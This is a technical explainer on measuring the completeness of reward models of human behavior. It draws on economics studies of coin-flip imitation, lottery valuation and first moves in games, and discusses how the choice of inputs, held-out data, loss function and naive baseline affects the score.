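# Completeness of a reward model: how much predictable human behavior it captures

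## What completeness measures and the two kinds of model it compares

A reward model explains human behavior using a reward function, which describes in numbers what a person wants, and a planner, which is a rule for how the person goes about getting it. Together they predict actions, such as the street a driver will take next or the move a chess player will make. Completeness, a measure from behavioral economics, is the share of the predictable part of people's behavior that a model captures. A model scores 0 if it predicts no better than a naive guess and 1 if no other model could predict better with the same information.

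Completeness helps researchers decide whether to keep improving a reward model. Suppose they fit a model to recorded behavior and test it on held-out data (behavior not used in the fitting), and it predicts the wrong action 40% of the time. A better model might cut that figure to 10%, or people in this situation might act so variably that no model with the same information could get below 39%. Researchers can't tell which is true from the 40% alone.

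### Rewards, planners and behavior cloning

The terms for describing sequential behavior come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about acting to earn reward. A state s is the situation a person faces at one moment, an action a is what the person does there, and a trajectory τ is the full sequence of states and actions. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state, and the return R(τ) is the sum of those numbers along a trajectory. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

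In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behavior. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) traces the problem to the computer scientists Ng and Russell, who wanted to recover the reward an expert is optimizing by observing the expert, and lists computational models of human and animal behavior among the motives for it. Completeness is relevant to predicting behavior, which *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists as one of three domains of work that applies the method to people. The other two are explaining cognition and helping humans and machines collaborate.

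A reward predicts nothing until a planner turns it into actions. The simplest planner always takes the trajectory with the highest return, but it gives zero probability to every slip and every detour, and real people make both. Researchers therefore often use a Boltzmann-rational planner, which gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled return:

P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Σ exp(β R(τ′))

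The sum runs over all trajectories τ′ available to the person. The parameter β sets how closely behavior follows the reward. For example, suppose a driver's reward is minus one per minute of travel, and the driver can choose between a 10-minute and a 12-minute route. At β = 0, the planner gives each route a probability of 50%. The shorter route's probability rises to 73% at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 2. For a single choice between two options, the formula becomes the logistic rule familiar to economists. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) uses that rule for the choice between cooperating and defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

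The formula as written suits cases where the action alone determines the next state. When chance also affects the next state, researchers use a step-by-step counterpart called the soft-optimal policy, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its long-run value. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines inverse reinforcement learning as recovering a reward whose soft-optimal policy imitates the expert. In practice, an algorithm starts with a provisional reward, computes the behavior it implies, compares that with the recorded behavior, adjusts the reward, and repeats.

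Behavior cloning uses supervised training on recorded pairs of states and actions to produce a direct behavior model, which maps situations to actions without a reward or planner. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, contrasts behavior cloning with inverse reinforcement learning using the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. Behavior cloning learns, for instance, to turn right at a particular intersection, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that best explains the routes as a whole. The text also describes the inverse problem as ill-posed, because several rewards can lead to the same optimal policy. Two rewards that imply the same policy make the same predictions and so get the same completeness, even if they differ greatly as accounts of what people want.

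Both kinds of model predict a person's next action, so researchers can score them with the same error measure on the same held-out data. Researchers test the reward model by comparing it with the direct behavior model, which does not assume that people pursue a reward and shows how well their actions could have been predicted.

### The definition

*Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines completeness as the fraction of the predictable variation in the data that a model captures. The article's manuscript (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal version. Pairs of inputs x (called features) and an outcome y are drawn from an unknown joint distribution P. A prediction rule f maps inputs to a predicted outcome. A loss function measures the error of each prediction, and the rule's expected error is its average loss on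 new draws from P.

Three rules enter the calculation. The naive baseline is a deliberately weak rule, such as guessing at random. The model supplies a family of rules, one for each setting of its parameters, and the family's best member represents it. The ideal rule picks, for every value of the inputs, the prediction with the lowest expected loss. Its error is the irreducible error, which no rule using those inputs can beat. Then

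completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

The denominator is the achievable gain, the most any model could improve on the baseline. The numerator is the part of that gain the model achieves. With real data, researchers estimate each expected error from held-out observations.

An example from Fudenberg and colleagues shows why the formula has to include the irreducible error. An outcome y depends on two inputs, x₁ and x₂. All three are either 0 or 1, and the four input combinations are equally common. The model predicts y = b(x₁ + x₂), with one weight, b. In one world, the chance that y equals 1 is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. In another world, the two mixed cases differ: the chance is 0.1 when only x₂ is 1 and 0.9 when only x₁ is 1. In both worlds, the best weight is 0.5 and the model's expected squared error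 is 0.125, because the model predicts 0.5 in the mixed cases and the squared error of that prediction is 0.25 whether y is 0 or 1.

In the world with even odds, the mixed cases are coin tosses, so no rule can get the error below 0.125. In the uneven world, a rule with a separate weight for each input lowers the error to 0.045. A naive baseline that always predicts 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The model's completeness is therefore 0.125/0.125 = 1 in the even world and 0.125/0.205, or about 0.61, in the uneven one.

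Completeness is closely related to R-squared, the share of an outcome's variance that a model explains. When the loss is squared error and the naive baseline always predicts the overall mean, the naive error equals the outcome's variance. The model's R-squared is then (naive error − model error)/naive error, and the highest R-squared that any rule could reach with the same inputs is (naive error − irreducible error)/naive error. Completeness is the first divided by the second. In the example, the model's R-squared is 0.5 in both worlds, but the highest possible R-squared is 0.5 in the even world and 0.82 in the uneven one. A model with a low R-squared can therefore be complete if no rule using the same inputs could do better. Completeness is also defined for other losses and baselines, where it no longer has this relation to R-squared.

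"Irreducible" means irreducible with the given inputs. If researchers measure more about the person or the situation, the ideal rule will predict at least as well as before, and a model that ignores the new information can lose completeness even though its predictions stay the same.

### Origin and three applications

Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) introduced the measure in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* They distinguished a theory's predictiveness, whether its predictions match the data, from its completeness, how close it comes to the best achievable performance. They pointed out that 55% accuracy is very good for predicting stock movements from past returns but very poor for predicting a planet's movement. In the same year, Peysakhovich and Naecker used machine learning as a benchmark for theories of choice under risk. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning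 to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, credits both lines of research with the idea of estimating the predictive limit.

The 2017 study tested the measure on people's attempts to imitate a coin. On the online labor platform Mechanical Turk, 537 workers each produced 50 strings of eight heads or tails, and another 101 workers produced 25 strings each. They had 30 seconds per string and were paid only for strings that an algorithm could not confidently identify as human-made. Dropping workers who had repeated any string in more than five rounds left 21,975 strings from 471 people. The task was to predict the eighth flip from the seven before it. The models came from two economic theories of how people misjudge randomness. In Rabin (2002), people behave as if drawing balls from an urn without putting them back, so a head makes another head less likely until the urn is refilled.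 In Rabin and Vayanos (2010), every past head lowers the chance of another, and this effect fades over time.

Always answering "50%" gives a squared error of 0.25. The better of the two theories, Rabin and Vayanos, reached 0.2492, an improvement of 0.0008 that looks negligible when measured against perfect prediction. However, a lookup table that records how often heads followed each of the 128 possible openings only reduced the error to 0.2439. Using that table as the benchmark, Kleinberg and colleagues put the theory's completeness at 13%. The later manuscript, with a benchmark error of 0.2441, puts it at 14%. The theory therefore captures some of what is predictable but misses most of it. Some of what it misses is simple. In the 2017 study, a decision tree with only two splits, built on quantities already used in the literature, achieved 38% of the possible gain.

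Prospect theory comes out very differently. Fudenberg and colleagues took 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who had stated the sure sum they considered equivalent to each of 50 lotteries with two possible prizes. Half of the lotteries involved gains and half losses. The inputs are the two prizes, z₁ and z₂, and the probability p of the first. The model, cumulative prospect theory, computes

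w(p) v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) v(z₂)

where v is a value function that bends differently for gains and losses and w distorts the stated probability, and then converts the result back into a sum of money. It has four free parameters. The naive baseline is the lottery's expected value.

The baseline's mean squared error is 103.81. Prospect theory's is 68.43, a typical miss of about 8 units of money. The best possible prediction from prizes and probabilities is the average answer to each lottery. Its error is still 65.58, because different people name different sums for the same lottery. Prospect theory thus achieves 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline. A new formula with the same three inputs could reduce the error only slightly more. However, the score does not distinguish a theory with the right structure from one flexible enough to fit most patterns. A companion measure, restrictiveness,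 addresses that.

Better prediction has to come from new inputs. In one test, people were sorted into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, and prospect theory was fitted to each group. On a separate set of test subjects, the theory's error fell to 57.14, below the irreducible error of 65.58 without group as an input. Adding the group also lowered the irreducible error, to 55.45, and the theory's completeness was 96%.

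The remaining application is predicting a player's first move in an unfamiliar game. Two players simultaneously choose among three actions each, and the prediction uses the 18 numbers in the payoff table. The model is the Poisson cognitive hierarchy. Players at level 0 choose at random, those at level 1 choose the best reply to level 0, and players at each higher level choose the best reply to a mix of all the levels below them. A Poisson distribution with one free parameter sets the proportion of players at each level, and the model predicts the action these players would choose most often overall. The error is the share of predictions that are wrong, which is two-thirds for random guessing.

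Fudenberg and colleagues scored the model on three overlapping selections from 486 games. Set A holds the 359 games in which no action is strictly dominated, meaning worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. Set B holds 161 games in which some outcome gives the two players a far higher combined payoff than they can get when one of them reasons by levels. Set C holds 175 games in which the level-1 action is clearly the best reply to random play.

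| Application | Naive error | Model error | Irreducible error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences (Rabin and Vayanos) | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |
| Lotteries (prospect theory) | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games, set A (cognitive hierarchy) | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games, set B (cognitive hierarchy) | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Games, set C (cognitive hierarchy) | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

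The model errs less often in set B than in set A, but its completeness is the same because people's choices in set B are also more uniform, which leaves more to predict. In set C it captures nearly all the predictable behavior. The same model can therefore score quite differently depending on the situations researchers give people, so a score means little without a description of those situations. Scores also change as a study develops. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version, reported 95% for prospect theory and 24% for the best theory of random sequences, but the later work supersedes these figures.

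### From economic models to reward models

Some of these economic models closely resemble a reward model. In prospect theory, the value function acts as the reward, and the distortion of probabilities is part of the planner, which describes how people pursue the reward. In the cognitive hierarchy model, the reward comes straight from the payoff table, and the only free parameter is in the planner. The completeness formula doesn't depend on a model's internal structure, so it applies unchanged to a model made up of a reward and a planner. The inputs are the state and anything else the researchers choose to include, the outcome is the action, and the free parameters are those of the reward and the planner.

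A Boltzmann-rational planner produces probabilities, whereas the cognitive hierarchy application used a single best guess. A natural error for probabilities is log loss, the average negative log probability that the model assigned to the actions people took. The irreducible error is then the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the action that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Cueva builds an analogue of completeness on this basis, dividing the model's reduction in description length from a baseline by the largest reduction possible given the entropy. Because Cueva's description length includes a penalty for the model's flexibility, the result is not interchangeable with a plain log-loss score.

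Sequential choice adds a complication that the three applications avoid, because each action in a trajectory changes the next state. In the applications, each lottery answer stands alone, and participants in the game experiments got no feedback until the session was over. A model that generates a whole drive can take one wrong turn and spend the rest of the route on streets the driver never saw. If the model instead predicts one turn at a time from the driver's actual position, a wrong prediction doesn't affect where it starts at the next intersection. The same reward model can therefore have very different errors on the two tasks. Economists' results on repeated games give no reason to expect uniformly high or low completeness for sequential choice. Liang reports that economic models are nearly complete at predicting average cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while experience-weighted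 attraction, a well-known learning model, reached only about 30% in another repeated game.

Estimating the irreducible error also gets harder. The lookup tables worked because people faced the same situations repeatedly, with an average of 179 answers per lottery, 50 choices per game and 164 strings per opening. Drivers and chess players soon reach states that appear only once in any dataset, and a table cannot predict behavior in a state it does not contain. Liang considers lookup tables unsuitable for most data from outside the laboratory. The substitute is a flexible machine-learning model, which for sequential behavior means the best direct behavior model available. This benchmark may miss regularities, in which case its error is higher than the irreducible error, the achievable gain looks smaller than it is, and the reward model's score is too high. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore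 treat a score against a machine-learning benchmark as an upper bound on completeness. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) reports scores of this kind for two models of risky choice. One covers about 97% of the distance from an expected-utility baseline to a flexible benchmark, and the other covers about 27%.

Completeness also depends on the planner, which somebody has to specify. Suppose the driver with β = 0.5 can turn right onto the 10-minute route, but a left turn now leads to two different 12-minute routes. A planner that weighs whole trajectories counts both of the slower routes and gives the right turn a probability of 58%. A planner that compares only the best route behind each turn gives it 73%. Both use the same roads and the same reward of minus one per minute, so if drivers in fact turn right 73% of the time, the trajectory planner will lose completeness because of how it plans, not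 because of the reward. Liang describes a similar ambiguity in economic theories built on quantities that nobody observes directly, such as utilities. When the predictions are bad, the theory may be wrong, or the researchers may have measured those quantities badly. A reward model's completeness score likewise evaluates the reward and the planner together, so a low score does not by itself show which of them to change.

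## Fixing the prediction task, the inputs and the error measure

A completeness score is specific to one prediction task, one list of inputs, one mix of situations and one error measure. Changing any of them can change both the achievable gain and the model's share of it. Researchers should fix all four before they fit a reward or train a benchmark. Otherwise, they may keep whichever combination gives their model the highest score.

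### Next action, trajectory or destination

Given a record of a drive, a model could predict the next turn from the driver's current position, the whole route from the starting point, or only the destination. Fudenberg and colleagues use the example of a price cut to show why the choice of task matters. A model may predict the total change in sales very well but not which customers will buy more. The task also affects the irreducible error. People choose differently in the same game, so no model can predict every player's action without mistakes. But if the task is to predict the most common action in each game, each game has one right answer and the irreducible error is zero.

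Under log loss, predicting the next action and predicting the whole trajectory are the same task. A trajectory's probability is a product of step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(τ) = log P(s₁) + Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here P(s₁) is the probability of the starting state, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the model's probability for the action at step t, and T is the probability that the environment moves to the next state. The starting and transition terms do not depend on how people choose. If every model in the comparison uses the same ones, they cancel when researchers subtract one error from another, and only the action terms affect completeness. *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the sum of the action terms the causal log-likelihood, and lets each action depend on all earlier states and actions. Researchers can total the log loss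 over every step of every held-out trajectory. If they first divide each trajectory's loss by its length, steps in shorter trajectories get more weight and the score can change.

A Boltzmann-rational planner assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, so researchers need its step probabilities. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the conversion. Without discounting, and with β included, it is

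Q(s, a) = β r(s, a) + expected V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where s′ is the next state, the sum runs over the available actions, and V is zero at the end of the trip. When the action alone determines the next state, adding log π along a trajectory makes each intermediate V cancel. What remains is βR(τ) − V(s₁), the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula. Take again the driver with β = 0.5 who can turn right onto a 10-minute route or left towards two 12-minute routes. The whole-trajectory formula gives each slower route 21%. Step by step, the left turn gets 42% and each continuation 50%, which again makes 21%.

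The two calculations can differ when chance affects the next state. *X-MEN* (2022) presents the whole-trajectory version, which multiplies the exponentiated return by the probability of the transitions. Suppose the same driver chooses between a street that always takes 10 minutes and a motorway that takes 8 or 12 minutes with equal probability. The whole-trajectory formula gives the motorway 61%. It also implies that drivers who take the motorway get the 8-minute trip 88% of the time, as if they could influence the outcome. The step-by-step formula, which is the soft-optimal policy, gives each road 50%. It meets the requirement, described in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), that an action must not depend on later states.

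Predicting the destination is a different task. A destination's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that end there, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into steps. A trajectory's log probability equals the log probability of its destination plus the log probability of the route given that destination. A planner that receives the destination as an input is tested only on the route, so even a perfect score would not show that it could predict where the driver was going.

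### Matching the inputs

The definition of completeness holds the inputs fixed, so the reward model and the benchmark must have access to the same ones. Suppose the planner receives only the current state, while the benchmark also receives the person's past actions or identity. The gap between them then has two parts:

planner error − benchmark error = (planner error − best error from the state alone) + (best error from the state alone − benchmark error)

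The first bracket measures what the reward and planner miss about how people respond to the state. If the benchmark is as good as possible, the second bracket measures the value of the extra information, which no reward or planner that uses only the state can recover.

On the lottery data, prospect theory scored 92% when both it and the benchmark used only the prizes and probabilities. The score would fall to about 73% if the theory's error of 68.43 were compared with the 55.45 of a benchmark that also divided people into three groups. The 73% is rough because the two errors come from different test samples. The drop would reflect differences between people and would not show whether the theory's value function has the wrong shape.

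Fudenberg and colleagues used the same groups of subjects for the theory and the benchmark when they scored the theory at 96%. They formed the groups from 100 training subjects with a clustering algorithm, then assigned each of 71 test subjects to the group whose answers were most similar. The benchmark predicted each group's average answer to each of 45 test lotteries. Because the groups were shared, the score cannot show whether a better way of sorting people would improve predictions. The value of the grouping is also uncertain, because the benchmark's error of 55.45 has a standard error of 6.26.

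Researchers can match a reward model's inputs to the benchmark's in the same way. They can let the reward weights or β vary by person or group, or include recent actions in the planner's state. Or they can remove the extra inputs from the benchmark and test only how the model handles the current state.

The opposite mismatch, in which the model uses information that the benchmark lacks, inflates the score. In the coin-flip data, Fudenberg and colleagues compared lookup tables with different inputs. A table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips achieved 59% of the gain available from the full sequence, and a table that used only the most recent flips achieved 36%. Their errors were 0.2464 and 0.2478, with standard errors of about 0.001, so the number of heads may not be the better input. The Rabin and Vayanos model uses all seven flips in order and is 14% complete. Measured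 against the table that counts heads, it would score about 22%.

Information from the future is a more serious leak. In a street network, the next recorded position shows which way the driver turned, so a benchmark that receives the whole recorded trajectory can reach near-zero error and make any planner look poor. The inputs have to exclude anything recorded after the moment of choice. Researchers should also check for state variables that carry information about past actions, such as a car's speed, and give them to both models or to neither.

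### The mix of situations and the held-out data

Overall completeness is a weighted average of the completeness in each state:

completeness = Σ ρ(s) G(s) κ(s) / Σ ρ(s) G(s)

Here ρ(s) is the share of the data that comes from state s, G(s) is the achievable gain there, and κ(s) is the model's completeness there. A state counts for more if it is common or if its achievable gain is large. Suppose the achievable gain is 1 on straight roads, where a model captures 98% of it, and 0.3 at complicated junctions, where the model captures 50%. If 90% of the data come from straight roads, overall completeness is 96%. It falls to 87% if half the data come from junctions, and to 50% if all of them do.

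In their 2019 version, Fudenberg and colleagues treat people's response to a given situation as fixed, but point out that the researcher often chooses the mix of situations. They would prefer the most economically relevant mix, but acknowledge that researchers may not know what it is. In recorded trips, the road network and the drivers' earlier choices determine the mix, so places people rarely visit hardly affect the score. Researchers can address this by reporting completeness separately for different kinds of states.

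The situations also need to vary in the features that the reward depends on. Cueva finds that when lotteries differ little in their payoffs, changing the curvature of the utility function has little effect on the predictions. Similarly, if every route in a dataset has the same toll, a route-choice model could give tolls any weight without changing its completeness.

Researchers then decide which data to hold out, and each option answers a different question:

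| Held out | What the score describes |
|---|---|
| Random single decisions | More decisions by the same people in the same situations |
| Whole trajectories | New trips by known people in known places |
| People | New people in known places |
| Environments | Behavior in places or games absent from the training data |

In their main analyses, Fudenberg and colleagues randomly divided individual decisions into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine. This works for separate lottery answers, but the steps of one car trip share a driver and a destination, so a random split would put neighboring steps in both the training and test data. A flexible benchmark could then fill in the missing steps from the rest of the trip. For sequential behavior, the smallest unit researchers should hold out is a whole trajectory.

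The test with three groups held out people but not lotteries. The models had the training subjects' answers to all 50 lotteries and each test subject's answers to five, so the 96% describes predictions for a new person after a short questionnaire. A person's identity helps only when the same person appears in the training data, and is therefore no use as an input when researchers hold out people.

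Holding out whole environments can change what the benchmark measures. A behavior-cloning model that has learned to turn right at one intersection may be of little use in another city, whereas a planner can compute routes from the new map. Liang expects economic models to be more portable than flexible machine-learning algorithms. If the reward model predicts better than the benchmark in the new city, the formula gives a completeness above 1, which means the benchmark's error is too high to stand in for the irreducible error. Fudenberg and colleagues leave measuring portability to future work. Researchers can report the error in new environments separately from completeness in familiar ones.

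### Log loss, squared error and accuracy

With log loss, completeness has a simple form. Let p(a | s) be how often people take action a in state s, and q(a | s) the model's probability for it. The model's expected log loss in that state is

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of people's choices, which is the same whatever the model predicts. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, from people to the model. It is zero when the model's probabilities match people's frequencies and positive otherwise. Averaged over states, the model's error is therefore the entropy plus KL(people, model), the naive error is the entropy plus KL(people, baseline), and the irreducible error is the entropy alone. Substituting these into the definition removes the entropy:

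completeness = 1 − KL(people, model) / KL(people, baseline)

Researchers average each KL over states before dividing. The result comes from *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020). The order of the arguments matters because KL is not symmetric. The paper's main text prints them in reverse, but its appendix derives the result using the order given here.

Suppose people turn right at a junction 73% of the time, and a planner predicts that turn with probability 58% and the baseline with 50%. KL(people, model) is 0.049 and KL(people, baseline) is 0.110, so the planner's completeness is 1 − 0.049/0.110, or 0.56. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang show that squared error has a matching form, with the mean squared difference from the ideal prediction replacing KL. Absolute error does not, because the extra error from a wrong prediction also depends on how the outcomes are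 spread.

Accuracy depends only on which action a model ranks first. At this junction the planner and people both favor the right turn, so the planner would count as fully complete even though the probability it gives that turn is 15 percentage points too low. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compare models that make probabilistic predictions, so they score each model by the probability it gives to the observed actions instead of by accuracy.

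The choice of error measure can reverse the ranking of two models. With squared error, Rabin's model of coin flips is 10% complete and Rabin and Vayanos's model is 14% complete. When Fudenberg and colleagues instead counted wrong guesses of the eighth flip, the scores were 19% and 9%. The reversal depends only on the models' error rates, 45% and 47.5%, but the 19% and 9% scores are doubtful because they also depend on an irreducible error rate of 23%. If that rate were correct, the irreducible squared error would be at most 0.18, well below the reported 0.2441.

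d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, set out requirements for a good error measure. One is that if a model's probabilities are at least as close to people's frequencies as another's for every action, and closer for some, it should get the lower error. The error rate fails this test. At the junction, a model that always predicts a right turn is wrong 27% of the time, while a model that draws its predictions at people's true frequencies is wrong 39% of the time. Log loss passes as long as the models give some probability to every action people take.

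d'Eon and colleagues nevertheless recommend squared error between predicted and observed frequencies over log loss for evaluating models. One of their reasons is that an error measure should be zero for a perfect prediction, and log loss is not. This matters less for completeness, which subtracts the irreducible error anyway. Their recommended measure also needs many observations of each situation, which trajectories rarely provide. The Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with each single action, differs from it only by an amount that does not depend on the model, so the two give the same completeness.

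For reward models, log loss is the natural main measure because it adds up over the steps of a trajectory. Fitting a Boltzmann-rational planner by maximum likelihood also minimizes log loss. However, a few actions to which the model assigned very low probability can dominate the average. The Brier score is a useful check because no single action can add more than 2 to the total.

### Actions with zero probability

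A deterministic planner assigns probability 1 to the action it chooses and 0 to every other action. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so if even one human action among thousands differs from the planner's choice, the average log loss is infinite and completeness is minus infinity.

The usual fix is to add a small error rate, ε. If K actions are available, the planned action gets probability 1 − ε and each of the others gets ε/(K − 1). Wright and Leyton-Brown do this in a model where players reason to different depths, with a separate error rate for each level above zero. They fit the parameters on training data and score the model on separate test data. If each state has a single planned action, the best-fitting ε is the share of training actions that differ from the planned one.

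Fitting ε, the predicted probability that a person departs from the plan, matters because an arbitrary value can change the score. If people follow the plan 90% of the time and have three actions to choose from, ε = 0.1 gives a log loss of 0.39, compared with 1.10 for random guessing. Setting ε to 0.001 raises the loss to 0.76. If the training data contain no departures, the fitted ε is zero, and any departure in the test data makes the loss infinite. Researchers can prevent this by adding one imaginary departure to the count.

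Cueva describes spreading the error either over all outcomes, including the predicted ones, or over only the unpredicted ones. When ε is fitted and every state has the same number of actions, the choice makes no practical difference. When the number of actions varies, the two conventions give different predictions, so researchers should say which they used.

A single error rate treats minor and serious mistakes as equally likely, but people tend to make serious ones less often. Cueva compared a fixed probability for every unpredicted outcome with a logistic rule that makes serious mistakes less likely, using the strategies of 96 people in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. The logistic rule gave a shorter description of the data for all five models of social preferences, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility. For the best model, the length fell from 2.22 to 1.86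 nats (units of natural-log loss) per person, compared with 2.08 for random guessing. However, Cueva set the fixed probability at one in eight instead of fitting it, which may have widened the gap.

Leaving out the error term can also distort a model's other parameters. In the 2020 paper, Fudenberg and colleagues scored models of first moves in 466 games under log loss. The cognitive hierarchy model, in which players above level 0 always choose a best reply, was 43.6% complete. A model with the same number of free parameters, one, but with only level-1 players and logistic errors, was 72.7% complete. The fitted hierarchy had an average level of 0.5, which puts 61% of players at level 0, where they choose at random. Adding logistic errors to the hierarchy raised the average level to 1.4 and cut the share at level 0 to 25%. This suggests that the parameter for depth of reasoning had partly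 been measuring players' errors.

A Boltzmann-rational planner gives every available action a positive probability, but that probability can be very close to zero. At β = 2, a route that takes 20 minutes longer than the best one has a probability of about e⁻⁴⁰. A single driver who takes it adds 40 nats to the total loss, about as much as 58 coin-flip choices. Mixing a small fitted error rate into the predictions limits this loss. The benchmark needs an error rate too, because a few overconfident predictions would raise its error and inflate the reward model's score.

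## Choosing the naive baseline

The naive baseline fixes the zero point of the completeness scale, so the same model gets a higher score when researchers compare it with a weaker baseline. Rearranging the definition shows how much the choice matters:

1 − completeness = (model error − irreducible error) / achievable gain

Low scores are far more sensitive to the baseline than high ones. The baseline affects only the denominator, so if a stronger baseline halves the achievable gain, the model's distance from full completeness doubles. A score of 92% would fall to 84%, and a score of 14% would fall to −72%.

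Fudenberg and colleagues tested how much completeness depends on the baseline, using the lottery data. They replaced their baseline, the lottery's expected value, with rules from expected-utility theory, in which a curve describes how much people value different amounts of money, and people take the stated probabilities at face value. They used three families of curves and drew 1,000 random values for the parameters. Prospect theory's completeness was at least 89% against all of these baselines, compared with 92% against expected value.

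The check covers a narrow range of baselines. Two of the three families, the power function and constant relative risk aversion, produce the same predictions over the range of values used. The minimum score of 89% also implies that every baseline had an error of about 91 or more, well above the irreducible error of 65.58. The score is stable across these weak baselines, but the check doesn't show how prospect theory would score against a simple rule that also distorts probabilities.

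### Six baselines for sequential behavior

| Baseline | What it predicts | What a positive score credits the model with |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over legal actions | Every available action is equally likely | Any knowledge of behavior, including which actions are common |
| Overall action frequencies | Each action is as likely as in the training data | Knowing when people depart from their usual actions |
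| Repeating the last action | The person does the same thing again | Predicting when people change what they are doing |
| Shortest path | The person takes the shortest route to a known destination | Anything learned beyond distance |
| Zero-reward planner | The same planner acts with every reward set to zero | What the reward adds to the environment's constraints |
| Obvious-goal planner | The same planner pursues only the obvious goal, such as winning | What the other parts of the reward add |

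The uniform baseline needs no training data. Its log loss is the average of ln K, where K is the number of legal actions in each state. If the baseline instead spread its probability over four compass directions at a junction with only two streets leaving it, the model's completeness score would be higher merely because the model has the street map.

Suppose drivers go straight at 80% of junctions and turn left or right at 10% each. Uniform guessing has a log loss of 1.10, while a rule that always predicts those three frequencies has a log loss of 0.64. A model that has learned only that drivers usually go straight would look useful against the uniform baseline but score zero against the frequency baseline. The frequency baseline needs action labels that mean the same thing in different states. "Go straight" does, but most individual chess moves are legal in only a few positions, so researchers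 would have to use broader categories, such as captures.

Repeating the last action is a strong baseline when observations are close together. If a sensor logs a car's steering ten times a second, nearly every action matches the one before, and a model can predict most of them without any information about the driver's aims. The baseline needs a fitted error rate to keep its log loss finite. If the reward model and the benchmark don't also receive the last action as an input, the baseline's error can fall below their irreducible error, which makes the denominator of completeness negative and the score meaningless.

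A shortest-path baseline needs an error rate. Alternatively, researchers can use a Boltzmann-rational planner whose only reward is minus the distance traveled. The planner is usually the fairer baseline because it predicts that drivers will take slightly longer routes more often than much longer ones.

The zero-reward planner can favor some actions over others. If it weighs whole trajectories, it makes them all equally likely, so each action's probability is proportional to the number of trajectories that begin with it. At the junction where a right turn leads to one route and a left turn leads to two, the zero-reward planner gives the right turn 33%, and uniform guessing gives it 50%. If drivers turn right 73% of the time, the zero-reward planner is the weaker baseline. The planner that gives the right turn 58%, which scored 0.56 against uniform guessing, scores about 0.85 against the zero-reward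 planner. On a map with loops, the number of trajectories is infinite unless researchers limit their length or forbid repeated visits, and that choice also changes the baseline. If the planner compares only the best route after each turn, zero reward gives the same baseline as uniform guessing.

Using an obvious-goal planner as the baseline can show that a model's added complexity doesn't improve its predictions. In *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*, Fudenberg and Liang scored the cognitive hierarchy model on 86 games and found it 76% complete against random play. But the best version of the model on these data was the level-1 rule alone, which is the best reply to random play, so the model would score zero with that rule as the baseline. Fudenberg and Liang then added a risk-aversion parameter to the level-1 rule. The new model predicted at least as well as a decision-tree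 algorithm that had beaten level 1, so it would score above zero against the level-1 baseline.

### How scores become negative

Fudenberg and colleagues treat the naive baseline as a worst case and assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces it. For example, prospect theory reproduces expected value when its value function is a straight line and it doesn't distort probabilities. The model's best parameter setting then can't have a higher expected error than the baseline, so the model's true completeness can't be negative.

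A Boltzmann-rational planner with a free β meets this assumption for the zero-reward baseline, because setting β to zero has the same effect as removing the reward. The planner may not meet it for the other baselines. To match overall action frequencies, even in a one-step choice, the reward must include a separate constant for each action. To match a rule that repeats the last action, the state must include that action and the reward must favor repeating it.

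Even when the assumption holds, the score can be negative on held-out data. A model fitted to a limited training sample inevitably fits some noise, while a uniform baseline has no parameters to fit. Chance variation in the test data can also make the score negative, especially when the achievable gain is small. In the coin-flip data, the theories' errors have a standard error of 0.0007, which is 12% of the achievable gain, so a theory no better than a coin toss could easily score −10%.

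Fixing the planner's temperature (the inverse of β) can produce far worse scores. Suppose 60% of drivers take a 10-minute route and 40% take a 12-minute one, and the reward is minus one per minute. With β fixed at 2, the planner gives the shorter route a probability of 98%. Its log loss is 1.62, compared with 0.69 for uniform guessing and an irreducible loss of 0.67, so its completeness is about −46. With β at 0.2, the same reward predicts the 60% almost exactly, and completeness is 1. The negative score comes entirely from the planner's overconfidence. The problem arises when the reward's scale is also fixed, as when researchers take the reward from the rules of a game. Fitting the scale can compensate for a badly chosen β.

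A score can also be negative because the baseline is outside the model class and predicts better than the model. On the coin-flip data, the lookup table that counts heads has a lower error than Rabin and Vayanos's theory, so the theory's completeness would be about −1.2 with that table as the baseline.

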